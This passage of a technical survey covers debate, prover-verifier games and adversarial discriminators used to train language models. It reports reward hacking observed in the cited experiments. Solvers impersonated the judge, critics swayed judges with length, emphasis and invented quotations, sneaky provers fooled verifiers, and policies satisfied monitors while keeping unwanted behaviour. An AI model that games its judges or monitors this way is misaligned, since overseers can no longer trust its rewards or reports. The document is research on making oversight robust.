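A perfect judge is much less of a problem for a player that chooses its own answer, because the player's rewards can still differ between attempts. If a solver writes four answers and two are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The reward goes flat only when the solver is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, as with any pass-or-fail verifier.

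The symmetric game, in which both players propose answers, gives a weaker signal. Suppose each player is right with probability q, and the judge flips a coin when both are right or both are wrong. A right answer wins on average

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2,

and a wrong one wins (1 − q)/2. The difference is always one half, compared with 1 when a perfect judge rules on a single answer. The coin flips also add noise, and once both players are always right, the rewards still vary but the variation is all noise. A judge that settled ties on the quality of the arguments would replace the coin flips with a reward for explaining well, or perhaps only for sounding convincing.

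Kenton and colleagues told the solver in its prompt to give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt, but after training it reached about the same peak. The solver could disobey the instruction, and it won more often when it did. A player forced to argue the false side would have had no correct answers to learn from.

### A critic that always wins

A solver that chooses freely can also learn nothing if the critic persuades the judge to reject every answer. The solver's rewards are then all 0 and the critic's are all 1, so neither gets a training signal from the verdict. In debate, a critic that hacks its reward by learning to exploit the judge can therefore flatten the solver's reward.

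The solver's training signal fades gradually as the critic gets closer to making the judge reject every answer. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 95 per cent of right answers and 99 per cent of wrong ones. By the formula for noisy verifiers, the solver's expected gradient is 1 − 0.01 − 0.95 = 0.04 times what a perfect judge would give. If 30 per cent of the solver's answers are right and the judge votes once on each, it will reject all the answers in 84 per cent of groups of eight.

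A hostile critic does less damage than these figures suggest if it makes the judge accept fewer answers overall but still accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the critic cuts the acceptance rate for right answers to 30 per cent. The judge is now much less accurate, but right answers still earn more reward, so the solver still learns in the right direction, at a quarter of the speed. Training pushes the solver towards wrong answers only if the judge starts to accept them more often than right ones.

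This may explain a concurrent experiment, discussed by Kenton and colleagues, that trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier math problems with a similar setup of solver, critic and weaker judge. The critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, but the solver's accuracy still rose. Kenton and colleagues think the policy had nearly mastered the problems before training, which is why its developers had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens.

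### Averaging the judge's votes

Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times on each debate and used each side's share of the votes as its reward. If six votes favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Irving and colleagues had already noted that noisy yes-or-no judgments can act as a smooth score.

Averaging several of the judge's votes makes small differences in reward easier to detect. In the example with the nearly unbeatable critic, eight votes per answer cut the share of completely flat groups from 84 to 26 per cent. For an answer that the judge accepts half the time, eight votes reduce the standard error of the reward from 0.5 to 0.18. But averaging does not remove the judge's systematic errors. If the judge accepts a certain wrong answer nine times out of ten, eight votes only give a steadier estimate of 0.9. If it gives the same verdict every time, the extra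 votes add no information.

The way the trainer combines votes also affects the reward. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as a remedy for the biases of one. A majority is often more accurate, but it can flatten the reward. Suppose individual votes accept two correct answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. Averaging the votes keeps the expected rewards 0.3 apart. A majority of 101 independent votes accepts the first answer about 98 per cent of the time and the second almost always, so the gap shrinks to 0.02. If the first answer gets fewer votes because of a real weakness, such as an unexplained step, majority voting leaves the solver little reward for fixing it.

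### Gemini against a weaker judge

In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic, and the judge was a frozen, smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both players could reason privately before writing the response the judge saw. The problems resembled those of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. On its own, the judge model solved about two-thirds of the problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly lower but soon passed the judge's.

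| Source of the solver's reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate's two-point gain therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. The comparison also pools three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings, and there was only one run with the answer key.

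The results after accuracy peaked are more important. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. The solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its answers contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60 per cent mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and accuracy held near its peak. This stability would matter a lot on a task with no answer key, where nobody can tell when to stop training.

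Some of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues lowered the learning rate by a factor of four for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver's answers, so at any given step the debating solver had trained less than the baseline. A baseline run at the lower rate would help to show how much of the stability comes from slower training. However, a solver that was only training slowly would have kept changing, but accuracy under debate leveled off about 40 per cent of the way through. Matches between nearby checkpoints of the solver and critic also suggest that both had stopped improving much by then.

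Training the critic also seems to have mattered. In preliminary runs, neither a frozen critic nor rules that allowed a draw did better than the judge alone. However, Kenton and colleagues cite another experiment that imitated training by picking the best of many sampled responses. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a reward that could not go flat. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other, even when both were right or both were wrong. The policy hacked this reward faster than the ordinary one because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

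### Word limits and their cost

All of the debate runs above limited the critic's visible response to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Without a limit, the critic's responses became much longer, and it won on almost all prompts because the judge favored length. The solver's accuracy also collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which accompanies the paper of the same name.

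A flat verdict explains why the solver would stop improving, but not why it would get worse. It may have got worse because it shares weights with the critic, so updates that teach the critic to be verbose can also change the solver. Another possible reason is that the few answers that still won did so because they withstood long attacks, not because they were right. Kenton and colleagues mention interference between the roles as a drawback of sharing weights, but do not test whether it caused the collapse.

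Irving and colleagues hoped that using the same weights for both players would keep them evenly matched. That is not enough in the solver-and-critic game because, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out, the critic sees the answer and can tailor its attack, while the solver must prepare for any attack.

Irving and colleagues suggested offsetting an advantage from the order of play with komi, the extra points that the second player receives in Go. This works only if the points are added before the judge decides who won. Adding 0.3 to the solver's share of the votes would have no effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant. Adding points to a score inside the judge could move some answers back across the threshold, but a model that only writes a verdict may have no such score. A word limit can also change the verdicts, because it changes what the judge reads.

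With the 150-word limit, the judge may miss a subtle error that takes longer to explain. The limit also doesn't stop all manipulation. At 150 words the critic still used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. At its best, the trained critic pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but at other times it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

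The critic quibbled with correct answers even when its prompt told it to confirm them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Suppose the judge accepts a right answer 80 per cent of the time after the critic confirms it and 60 per cent of the time after a quibble. The critic then earns 0.2 for confirming and 0.4 for quibbling, so training favors quibbling. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behavior in principle, because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic's honesty would then matter only through its effect on the solver's reward.

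An extra round of debate can help if the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge quickly when there was no critic, more slowly with a critic, and slower still when the solver could write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the stronger judge. But the players did not argue better. The critic invented quotations from the solver's answer, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

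### Teaching a critic to be right

The critic's reward stopped rising early in the main experiment. To find out whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic with the answer key in two ways. One version was rewarded for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned this reasonably well, so it could recognize errors. The other version was rewarded only when it led the frozen judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

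Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy or too stubborn, but leave the question open. Either problem would weaken the signal. If the judge accepts a wrong solution 90 per cent of the time after a poor critique and 86 per cent of the time after a good one, the good critique receives a reward of about 0.14 on average and the poor one about 0.10. With eight votes, the standard error of each reward is more than 0.1, so the poor critique would often score higher by chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 225 votes per critique.

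A developer could separate the two explanations by running the judge many times on the same transcripts. If good critiques clearly change the judge's average verdict, the problem is noise, and more votes would help. If the average hardly moves, the judge is insensitive to critiques, and more votes would only measure that average more precisely. A different judge, or one trained to check specific claims, would then be more useful.

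Even with a better judge, this critic would learn little from many solutions. If the judge already accepts a correct solution every time, any critique that doesn't change the verdict earns the full reward. The critic learns most from solutions where the judge's verdict is wrong but a critique can still change it.

### When a critic improves the verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined judges' verdicts without training any model on them. A stronger model answered a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires inferring a rule from colored grids, and a weaker model judged the answer. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge read only the stronger model's arguments for its answer. In debate, it also read the arguments of a critic, which could agree or disagree. The paper scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which gives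 equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the answer itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
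| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers correct verdicts only. The changes for the bottom two pairs could be due to chance. The gain for the top pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

The critic helped only when it classified answers better than a judge that saw only the answer. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Those judges also tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. There were only five pairs, and both problems appeared in the same two, so the experiment can't show which problem matters more.

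Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds math problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability. The solve rates in the table show that no single threshold fits all tasks, because the two puzzle judges solved far fewer problems than the two code judges that gained nothing. Comparing the critic with the judge on the same answers is a more useful test, and a developer can do it before training.

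Where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting right answers stayed about the same. For a solver trained on these verdicts, that would raise the factor 1 − α − β by 0.07 to 0.10. It would also remove some of the errors most likely to cause reward hacking, since accepting a wrong answer trains the solver to repeat its mistake.

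This result may not hold once the critic is trained. The critics in this experiment could agree with a right answer, so whether they agreed was informative in itself. Kenton's critic earned a reward of 1 − r and almost stopped conceding. When a critic always objects, the judge can learn only from the content of the objection. Rebuttals are more useful against a critic that has learned to object even to right answers, which may explain why they helped Kenton's weakened judge but added nothing for Elasky and colleagues, who found the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

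### Provers and verifiers of different strengths

The judge was frozen in the experiments so far, but in a prover–verifier game it is trained too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained a prover to argue for an assigned answer, true or not, and a verifier to find the correct one. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, and the prover always argued that it did. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign if there was one, or of the most similar patch if there wasn't. The verifier learned to check that location.

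A prover arguing for the false side could still learn here, for two reasons. Its messages were lists of real numbers, so gradients from the verifier could reach it. Its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gave its side, and this loss stays steep when that probability is small, like the log D reward for a GAN generator.

The game can nevertheless get stuck before the players learn anything useful. A verifier that ignores the messages gives the prover the same reward for every message, and it has no reason to start reading them if they are uninformative. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, and it is a stable outcome when both players choose their strategies at the same time. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information against it. Anil and colleagues proved that the game has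 only the desired solutions when the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the problem and the prover then responds.

Such proofs describe the outcome when each player plays optimally, but training may not reach that outcome. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a related game, prover–estimator debate, and reported misaligned incentives even though they had designed the rewards to follow the theory.

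*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models solving grade-school math problems. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. In each round, a new verifier was trained on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, and then the prover was trained against it.

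Their most successful reward compared each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Solutions at or below the average earned −1. Those above it earned the difference, negated if their correctness didn't suit the role. Lowering all the verifier's scores equally would leave this reward unchanged, so strictness alone could not flatten it.

The verifier's size had a large effect on what the prover learned. Training went well when the verifier had been trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling, incorrect solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier became no harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can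 more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. The reward from the equal-sized verifier does not seem to have been flat, since the prover kept improving at the task.

Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After the initial round, no sneaky prover fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, but two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round four on a verifier a thousandth of its size. In a separate experiment, the prover trained only to raise the verifier's score, with no roles and no check for correctness, and larger verifiers led to higher peak accuracy. Stronger verifiers evidently still gave the prover enough differences in score to learn from.

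Training against a small verifier also made the prover's solutions easier to check than rewarding correctness alone did. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correctness, human checkers with 45 seconds per solution struggled to tell right solutions from wrong ones. After several rounds against a small verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct, although the prover trained only for correctness solved more problems.

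An alternative reward, which gave a fixed penalty to incorrect solutions from the helpful prover and correct ones from the sneaky prover, worked less well. The two provers' styles became so different that a very small classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Since helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, the verifier could do well in training by recognizing the style, like a text detector that relies on length. With the more successful reward, the styles also separated in the first round, but by the last round the small classifier could do little better than guess.

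## Keeping detector and policy in balance during joint training

Kirchner and colleagues kept each verifier fixed while the prover learned, then trained a new one for the next round. Many other methods update the detector and the policy together, so the developer has to control how fast each one learns. The usual controls are a warm-up phase and the detector's size, update frequency, loss function and store of old outputs.

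Without such controls, the detector usually learns faster. It trains on labeled examples, and each label shows which way its score for that example should move. The policy gets one number for a whole output, and it can learn about a better output only after sampling it. Suppose a policy opens 99 per cent of its answers with a phrase that the reference texts never use. Almost every policy answer in the discriminator's first batch contains the phrase, so the discriminator can quickly learn to recognize it. The policy can learn to drop the phrase only from groups in which at least one answer lacks it, which is 8 per cent of groups of eight. The policy also has to remove every difference that the discriminator can find, because one reliable difference is enough to tell the outputs apart.

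The detector can also fall behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how one discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained and its rewards noisy and easy to hack. The paper's remedy is to update the discriminator several times per policy update, train it on stored examples from earlier iterations, and clip extreme rewards.

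### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Chi and colleagues train a student model to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, using a method they call Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a raw score. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and the discriminator trains with a Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's response above each of them. The student trains with GRPO, using the raw scores as rewards. Both networks first warm up for one epoch, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's responses token by token and the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. Two epochs of adversarial training follow.

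Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response against a reference answer that GPT-4o had written, on a scale where 50 means the two are equally good. On 500 held-out chat prompts, a 14-billion-parameter (14B) Qwen student scored 52.1, compared with 51.7 for the teacher and 50.6 for the same student trained only by supervised imitation. The next table shows the results for two smaller students when Chi and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

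| Student | Training | Chat prompts | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | GAD with a 3B discriminator | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 3B | Cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B | Supervised imitation only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 7B | GAD with a 7B discriminator | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 7B | No student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
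| 7B | Supervised imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |

Skipping the student's warm-up lowered its score. Chi and colleagues think the wide gap this left between student and teacher made them too easy for the discriminator to tell apart, but the student also missed an epoch of direct imitation, which could explain the lower score just as well. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up, which left the discriminator too weak at the start rather than too strong, lowered the score further. The student ended up slightly below supervised imitation alone, so the adversarial training had not helped.

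### Does a larger discriminator hurt?

Chi and colleagues conclude from the size comparison that a balanced pair of networks is crucial. The larger discriminator did worse in all four comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 points, reported without error bars or repeated runs. The choice of judge can change a score difference by more than that. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B student with GAD. Its lead over supervised imitation on chat prompts was 0.1, 0.2 or 1.8 points, depending on which of three language models graded the responses.

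It is also unclear whether the larger discriminators were stronger, because Chi and colleagues did not report how accurately each discriminator ranked the responses, or how far apart it scored different responses by the same student. The default discriminator has the advantage of starting as a copy of the student, which a larger one cannot do. Because GRPO standardizes the raw scores, a discriminator would not flatten the reward just by giving more extreme scores. If the larger discriminators did hurt training, it was probably because they ranked the student's responses less usefully. The results are good evidence that doubling the discriminator's size brought no benefit, but weak evidence that a more accurate discriminator is harmful.

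*GLARE* (2026), a method for forecasting social dynamics, provides part of the missing evidence. Its 7B discriminator's training loss fell faster and much lower than its 3B discriminator's, so the larger model was better at separating human continuations from generated ones. The developers chose the 3B model for this reason. They caution that a wide margin between human and generated text does not show whether the reward distinguishes useful variations among the policy's own outputs, and that their choice is not proof against a dominant discriminator.

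*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) improved accuracy even when the discriminator was as large as the policy. It paired a 7B math model with a 1.5B discriminator, and an 8B model with an 8B discriminator because no smaller version was available. Accuracy on AIME 2024 problems rose by 7.3 points for the 7B model and 10.0 for the 8B model, although the 8B model started lower and had more room to improve.

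### What the pairwise loss changes

Ma and colleagues worked out what a discriminator like GAD's would learn with unlimited data and capacity. For a given prompt, let τ(i) be the probability that the teacher writes response i, and q(i) the probability that response i appears among the student responses in the discriminator's training data. If d is the score of response i minus the score of response j, these two responses contribute

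τ(i) q(j) log(1 + e^(−d)) + τ(j) q(i) log(1 + e^d)

to the average Bradley–Terry loss. The first term covers cases where the teacher wrote i and the student wrote j, and the second covers the reverse. Setting the derivative to zero gives

d = log(τ(i)/q(i)) − log(τ(j)/q(j)).

The ideal score of a response is therefore the logarithm of its density ratio plus a constant. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect GRPO.

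The logit of an ideal cross-entropy discriminator equals the same log density ratio, without the constant. If the student trains on raw scores in both cases, the two ideal discriminators would give it the same advantages. The 1.0-point lead of the Bradley–Terry loss in Chi and colleagues' experiment must then come from imperfect training or from chance. The pairwise loss may help because it compares two responses to the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn how teacher-like a typical response to each prompt looks.

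The pairwise loss puts no limit on how far apart the discriminator can score the teacher's and student's responses. Once the teacher's response scores 5 points higher than the student's, the loss gradient is only 0.7 per cent of its maximum, but it still pushes the scores apart. The discriminator also gets very little correction on how it ranks the student's responses against each other, as with the confident classifiers discussed earlier.

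### Remembering old outputs

The density ratio depends on q, which changes every time the student learns. Ma and colleagues argue that a discriminator trained only on the latest responses can forget mistakes that the student has recently stopped making. Their method keeps a pool of 4,096 comparisons from about the last 16 training steps, each with its prompt, teacher response and student response, and draws half of every discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on its new responses, and the discriminator trains on no more examples than it would without the pool.

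Ma and colleagues' simplest example has two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher writes A 80 per cent of the time, and the current student writes it 20 per cent of the time. An ideal discriminator trained on fresh responses scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students wrote A half of the time and supply half of the student responses in the discriminator's batch, the gap shrinks to 2.01. Ma and colleagues see this as a less excessive reaction to one version of the student. But the smaller gap would not by itself change a GRPO update, because a group with only two different scores has the same standardized advantages whatever the distance between them. As they point out, including recent students' responses matters only if it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing.

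That requires at least three kinds of response. The next table adds invented numbers to another of their examples, in which a student has just switched from hallucinating to refusing to answer.

| Response | Teacher | Current student | Recent students | Score from fresh responses | Score with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| Hallucinated | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.00 | −1.61 |
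| Refusal | 5% | 45% | 5% | −2.20 | −1.61 |

With fresh responses only, the student's average score is −0.69. Hallucinations score above that average, so training makes them more likely again, and the student may alternate between its two bad habits. With the pool, the average is −0.51, and both habits score well below it.

The pool also distorts the reward by penalizing behavior the student no longer produces. Ma and colleagues proved that the pool makes the learned reward more accurate if it reduces random error by more than the error this distortion adds, but the theorem does not establish that real training meets this condition. Keeping only recent student data limits the distortion. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies from a teacher's recorded behavior, keeps the latest four batches, whereas VARL samples from the whole run.

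The pool improved on GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four test sets, with average gains between 1.0 and 2.0 points. The 24 results are not independent, since they share prompts and students, but Ma and colleagues also trained each student with three random seeds. When the final discriminators from one pair of runs scored the same responses, their rankings within each group had an average correlation of 0.80. The pool had therefore changed which responses training would favor, which is necessary for it to affect GRPO.

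### Learning from a discriminator that is usually right

Ma and colleagues also measured the discriminator's accuracy, which the earlier size comparison does not include. Before each of 748 updates in one run, they checked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above a new response from the student.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over time | Lowest accuracy | Times below 50% |
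|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | 89.4% | 8.7 points | 41.4% | 6 |
| With the pool | 90.3% | 6.8 points | 46.1% | 1 |

Under GAD, the discriminator recognized the teacher about nine times in ten, and the student still improved. With the pool, the discriminator was slightly more accurate on average, and the student learned more. High accuracy alone does not stop learning, because the student's responses can still get different raw scores when the teacher's nearly always score higher. The measurements don't show what would happen at 99.9 per cent accuracy. Accuracy also depends on both the discriminator and the student, so the steadier accuracy could partly reflect a student that changed more smoothly.

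### Pausing the detector

Damani and colleagues pause VARL's discriminator at 80 per cent accuracy, but that threshold does not apply directly to GAD's discriminator. VARL's classifies single answers, while GAD's compares pairs, which is easier. If teacher and student scores follow bell curves of equal width, a discriminator that ranks 89.4 per cent of pairs correctly, as GAD's does, would classify about 81 per cent of single responses correctly. The two discriminators may therefore have separated their classes about equally well.

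*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) used the reward to decide when to pause the discriminator's training. The policy plays chords to accompany a live melody without seeing the notes to come. When it was trained for harmony without a discriminator, it repeated a few safe chords. Wu, Brade and colleagues then added the reward −log(1 − D) from a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs. They trained the discriminator with label smoothing.

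For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updated once for every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when its average reward over the latest three policy updates exceeded 1.0. The discriminator updated 40 times in the first phase and 27 times over the remaining 800 policy updates. These counts are only a rough guide to relative speed, because the discriminator's peak learning rate was 180 times the policy's.

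A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator stays paused until it rates the policy's chords as more likely real than not. Near that level the reward is still informative. If the reward had already gone flat because D was near zero, pausing the discriminator would keep it from becoming more confident but would not restore the signal. So preventing early saturation is probably as important as the pause, and a slow start or a well-trained initial policy can do that.

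Adding the discriminator reward raised a diversity score from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real songs, and slightly improved harmony. The diversity gain held across three random seeds and with Dr. GRPO in place of PPO. But without a run in which the discriminator updated freely, we can't tell how much the schedule contributed.

Two other changes did reduce performance. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing diversity. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords lowered diversity to 23.5. Wu, Brade and colleagues suspect the extra information helped the discriminator memorize the training songs. As with VARL's story summaries, limiting the discriminator's input may have made its reward more useful.

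### Critics that learn by trial

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) uses a language model that reasons in words before giving a verdict as its detector. The detector learns through a policy gradient, with a reward for correct verdicts, so it loses much of the speed advantage of supervised classification. The paper's method, RARO, uses one model as both policy and critic and adjusts the balance through the weights on the two losses. The weights were equal for Countdown, a number puzzle whose answers are easy to check. For the DeepMath problems, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, the critic's loss had eight times the policy's weight, apparently because the critic would otherwise have fallen behind.

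A critic that judges one answer at a time has to guess once the policy writes as well as the expert, which makes the reward noisy. Cai and Provilkov therefore used a relativistic critic, which compares the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question and either picks the better one or labels them a tie. On the math tasks, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic receives 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie.

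If the critic can pick the expert's answer with probability p, its average reward for choosing is p. Declaring a tie gives it 0.55, so a tie is better whenever p is below that. When the critic can't tell the policy's answer from the expert's, the policy therefore gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. This makes the reward flat, but the random reward would have contained no information either.

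A weak critic can also flatten the reward by declaring ties between answers that differ. When Cai and Provilkov removed the critic's written reasoning, the critic called every comparison a tie and the policy stopped learning. In the full method, about 70 per cent of verdicts were ties after 150 steps, yet the policy kept improving.

Half of the critic's comparisons come from a store of all earlier policy answers. Without this store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output only ties. Cai and Provilkov think the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. The table shows the final accuracy of a 1.5B model on DeepMath.

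| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 50.9% |
| RARO | 41.3% |
| RARO without the tie option | 38.6% |
| RARO with a critic that judges single answers | 36.9% |
| RARO without the critic's reasoning | 35.9% |
| RARO without stored answers | 35.4% |
| Supervised imitation | 35.7% |

Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.9 points, so it is unclear whether the tie option helps. Removing the stored answers erased the whole gain over supervised imitation.

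RARO was less stable on poetry, where the policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated, although the overall trend was upward. The critic's reward for a tie was only 0.5 in this task, so choosing a winner had a higher expected reward whenever the critic could do even slightly better than chance. That may have encouraged the critic to act on temporary quirks in the policy's poems. Cai and Provilkov also suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect real ambiguity about which poem is better.

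*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the critic to naming one claim or test case that it expects a draft to fail. An external validator then checks it, and the draft passes if the critic has not found a real error. At first, the critic's objections were often minor or wrong, and the share of correct claims in biographies by an 8B model fell from 0.653 to 0.641. The share rose to 0.889 as the critic improved.

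A perfect critic would be no use in this game until some drafts contained no errors. The 8B model's eight-sentence biographies initially contained about 12 false claims out of 34, so a perfect critic would find one in every draft and fail them all, much as happens in debate when the critic always wins. A critic that picked one claim at random would fail a typical draft 35 per cent of the time and a draft with only six false claims 18 per cent of the time, so the better draft would get a higher reward on average.

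### The cost of a frozen detector

Freezing the detector gives the policy a stable target, but also time to find the detector's errors. Chi and colleagues trained GAD's discriminator for two epochs against a fixed student before freezing it, so it was not simply under-trained. The student still learned to exploit it after about 300 steps, whereas joint training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Joint training may still have encouraged longer responses. The 7B student's responses to chat prompts averaged 345 tokens before training and 414 after GAD, compared with 329 for the teacher. Chi and colleagues also rejected checkpoints whose responses had an unacceptable length, so the final models may understate how much length drifted during training.

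*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) trained policies against a frozen reward model and graded them with a larger one that stood in for human judgment. As a policy moved away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, its training reward kept rising, while its grade rose and then fell. Larger reward models were harder to over-optimize, which is a good reason to use a strong detector if it will stay frozen. A policy trained against a monitor may similarly learn to satisfy the monitor while keeping the behavior the developer wanted to remove.

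Wu, Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern with newer models. When they trained an 8B model against the frozen reward model ArmoRM, its KL divergence rose without a matching gain in factual accuracy. With RLAC, accuracy rose along with KL divergence. But RLAC also checked claims against Wikipedia, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing the reward model.

Freezing RLAC's own critic is a better test. In code generation, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds. Fewer errors in the code could explain part of the fall, but a critic that kept training stayed above 39 per cent even though the policy facing it wrote better code. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the policy scored 92.1 per cent with the frozen critic and 93.3 per cent with the trained one, a difference of about two of the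 164 problems.

A 4B model writing biographies appeared to do slightly better when trained against a frozen critic, with 82.5 per cent of its claims correct, compared with 81.7 per cent when the critic kept learning. It achieved this by writing less, which a developer who tracked only the percentage would have missed. With the frozen critic, its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct claims, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic.

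A frozen detector can still be useful when another reward limits what the policy gains by fooling it. Liu and colleagues split a math model's reasoning into short slices and rewarded the model both for the share of slices a discriminator approved and for a correct final answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 56.3 per cent with the answer reward alone, 58.6 per cent with a frozen discriminator added, and 61.3 per cent when the discriminator trained too. They warn that joint training can make a discriminator too lenient. A discriminator that approved every slice would give a flat reward despite being a worse detector. To prevent this, they also reward the discriminator when its verdicts match whether the final answer is correct.

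VARL and the music system freeze the discriminator for short periods. When the policy learns to fool the discriminator, the discriminator's accuracy falls and the reward it gives rises, which are the conditions that restart its training. In the second phase of the music experiment, the discriminator updated on average about once every 30 policy updates. An exploit restarts the discriminator's training only if it is common enough to shift the average accuracy or reward. If the policy fools the discriminator on a few prompts and fails on the rest, the discriminator could stay frozen while training continues to reward the exploit on those prompts.

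## Regularization and label smoothing

Unlike pausing the discriminator, regularization changes its scores. It adds noise, a penalty or a constraint to the discriminator's training so that the discriminator separates reference outputs from the policy's less sharply than the data would allow. Label smoothing changes the training targets, for example from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1. Both make the discriminator's probabilities less extreme, but this helps the policy only if it also makes the scores differ more between the policy's own outputs.

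### Input noise

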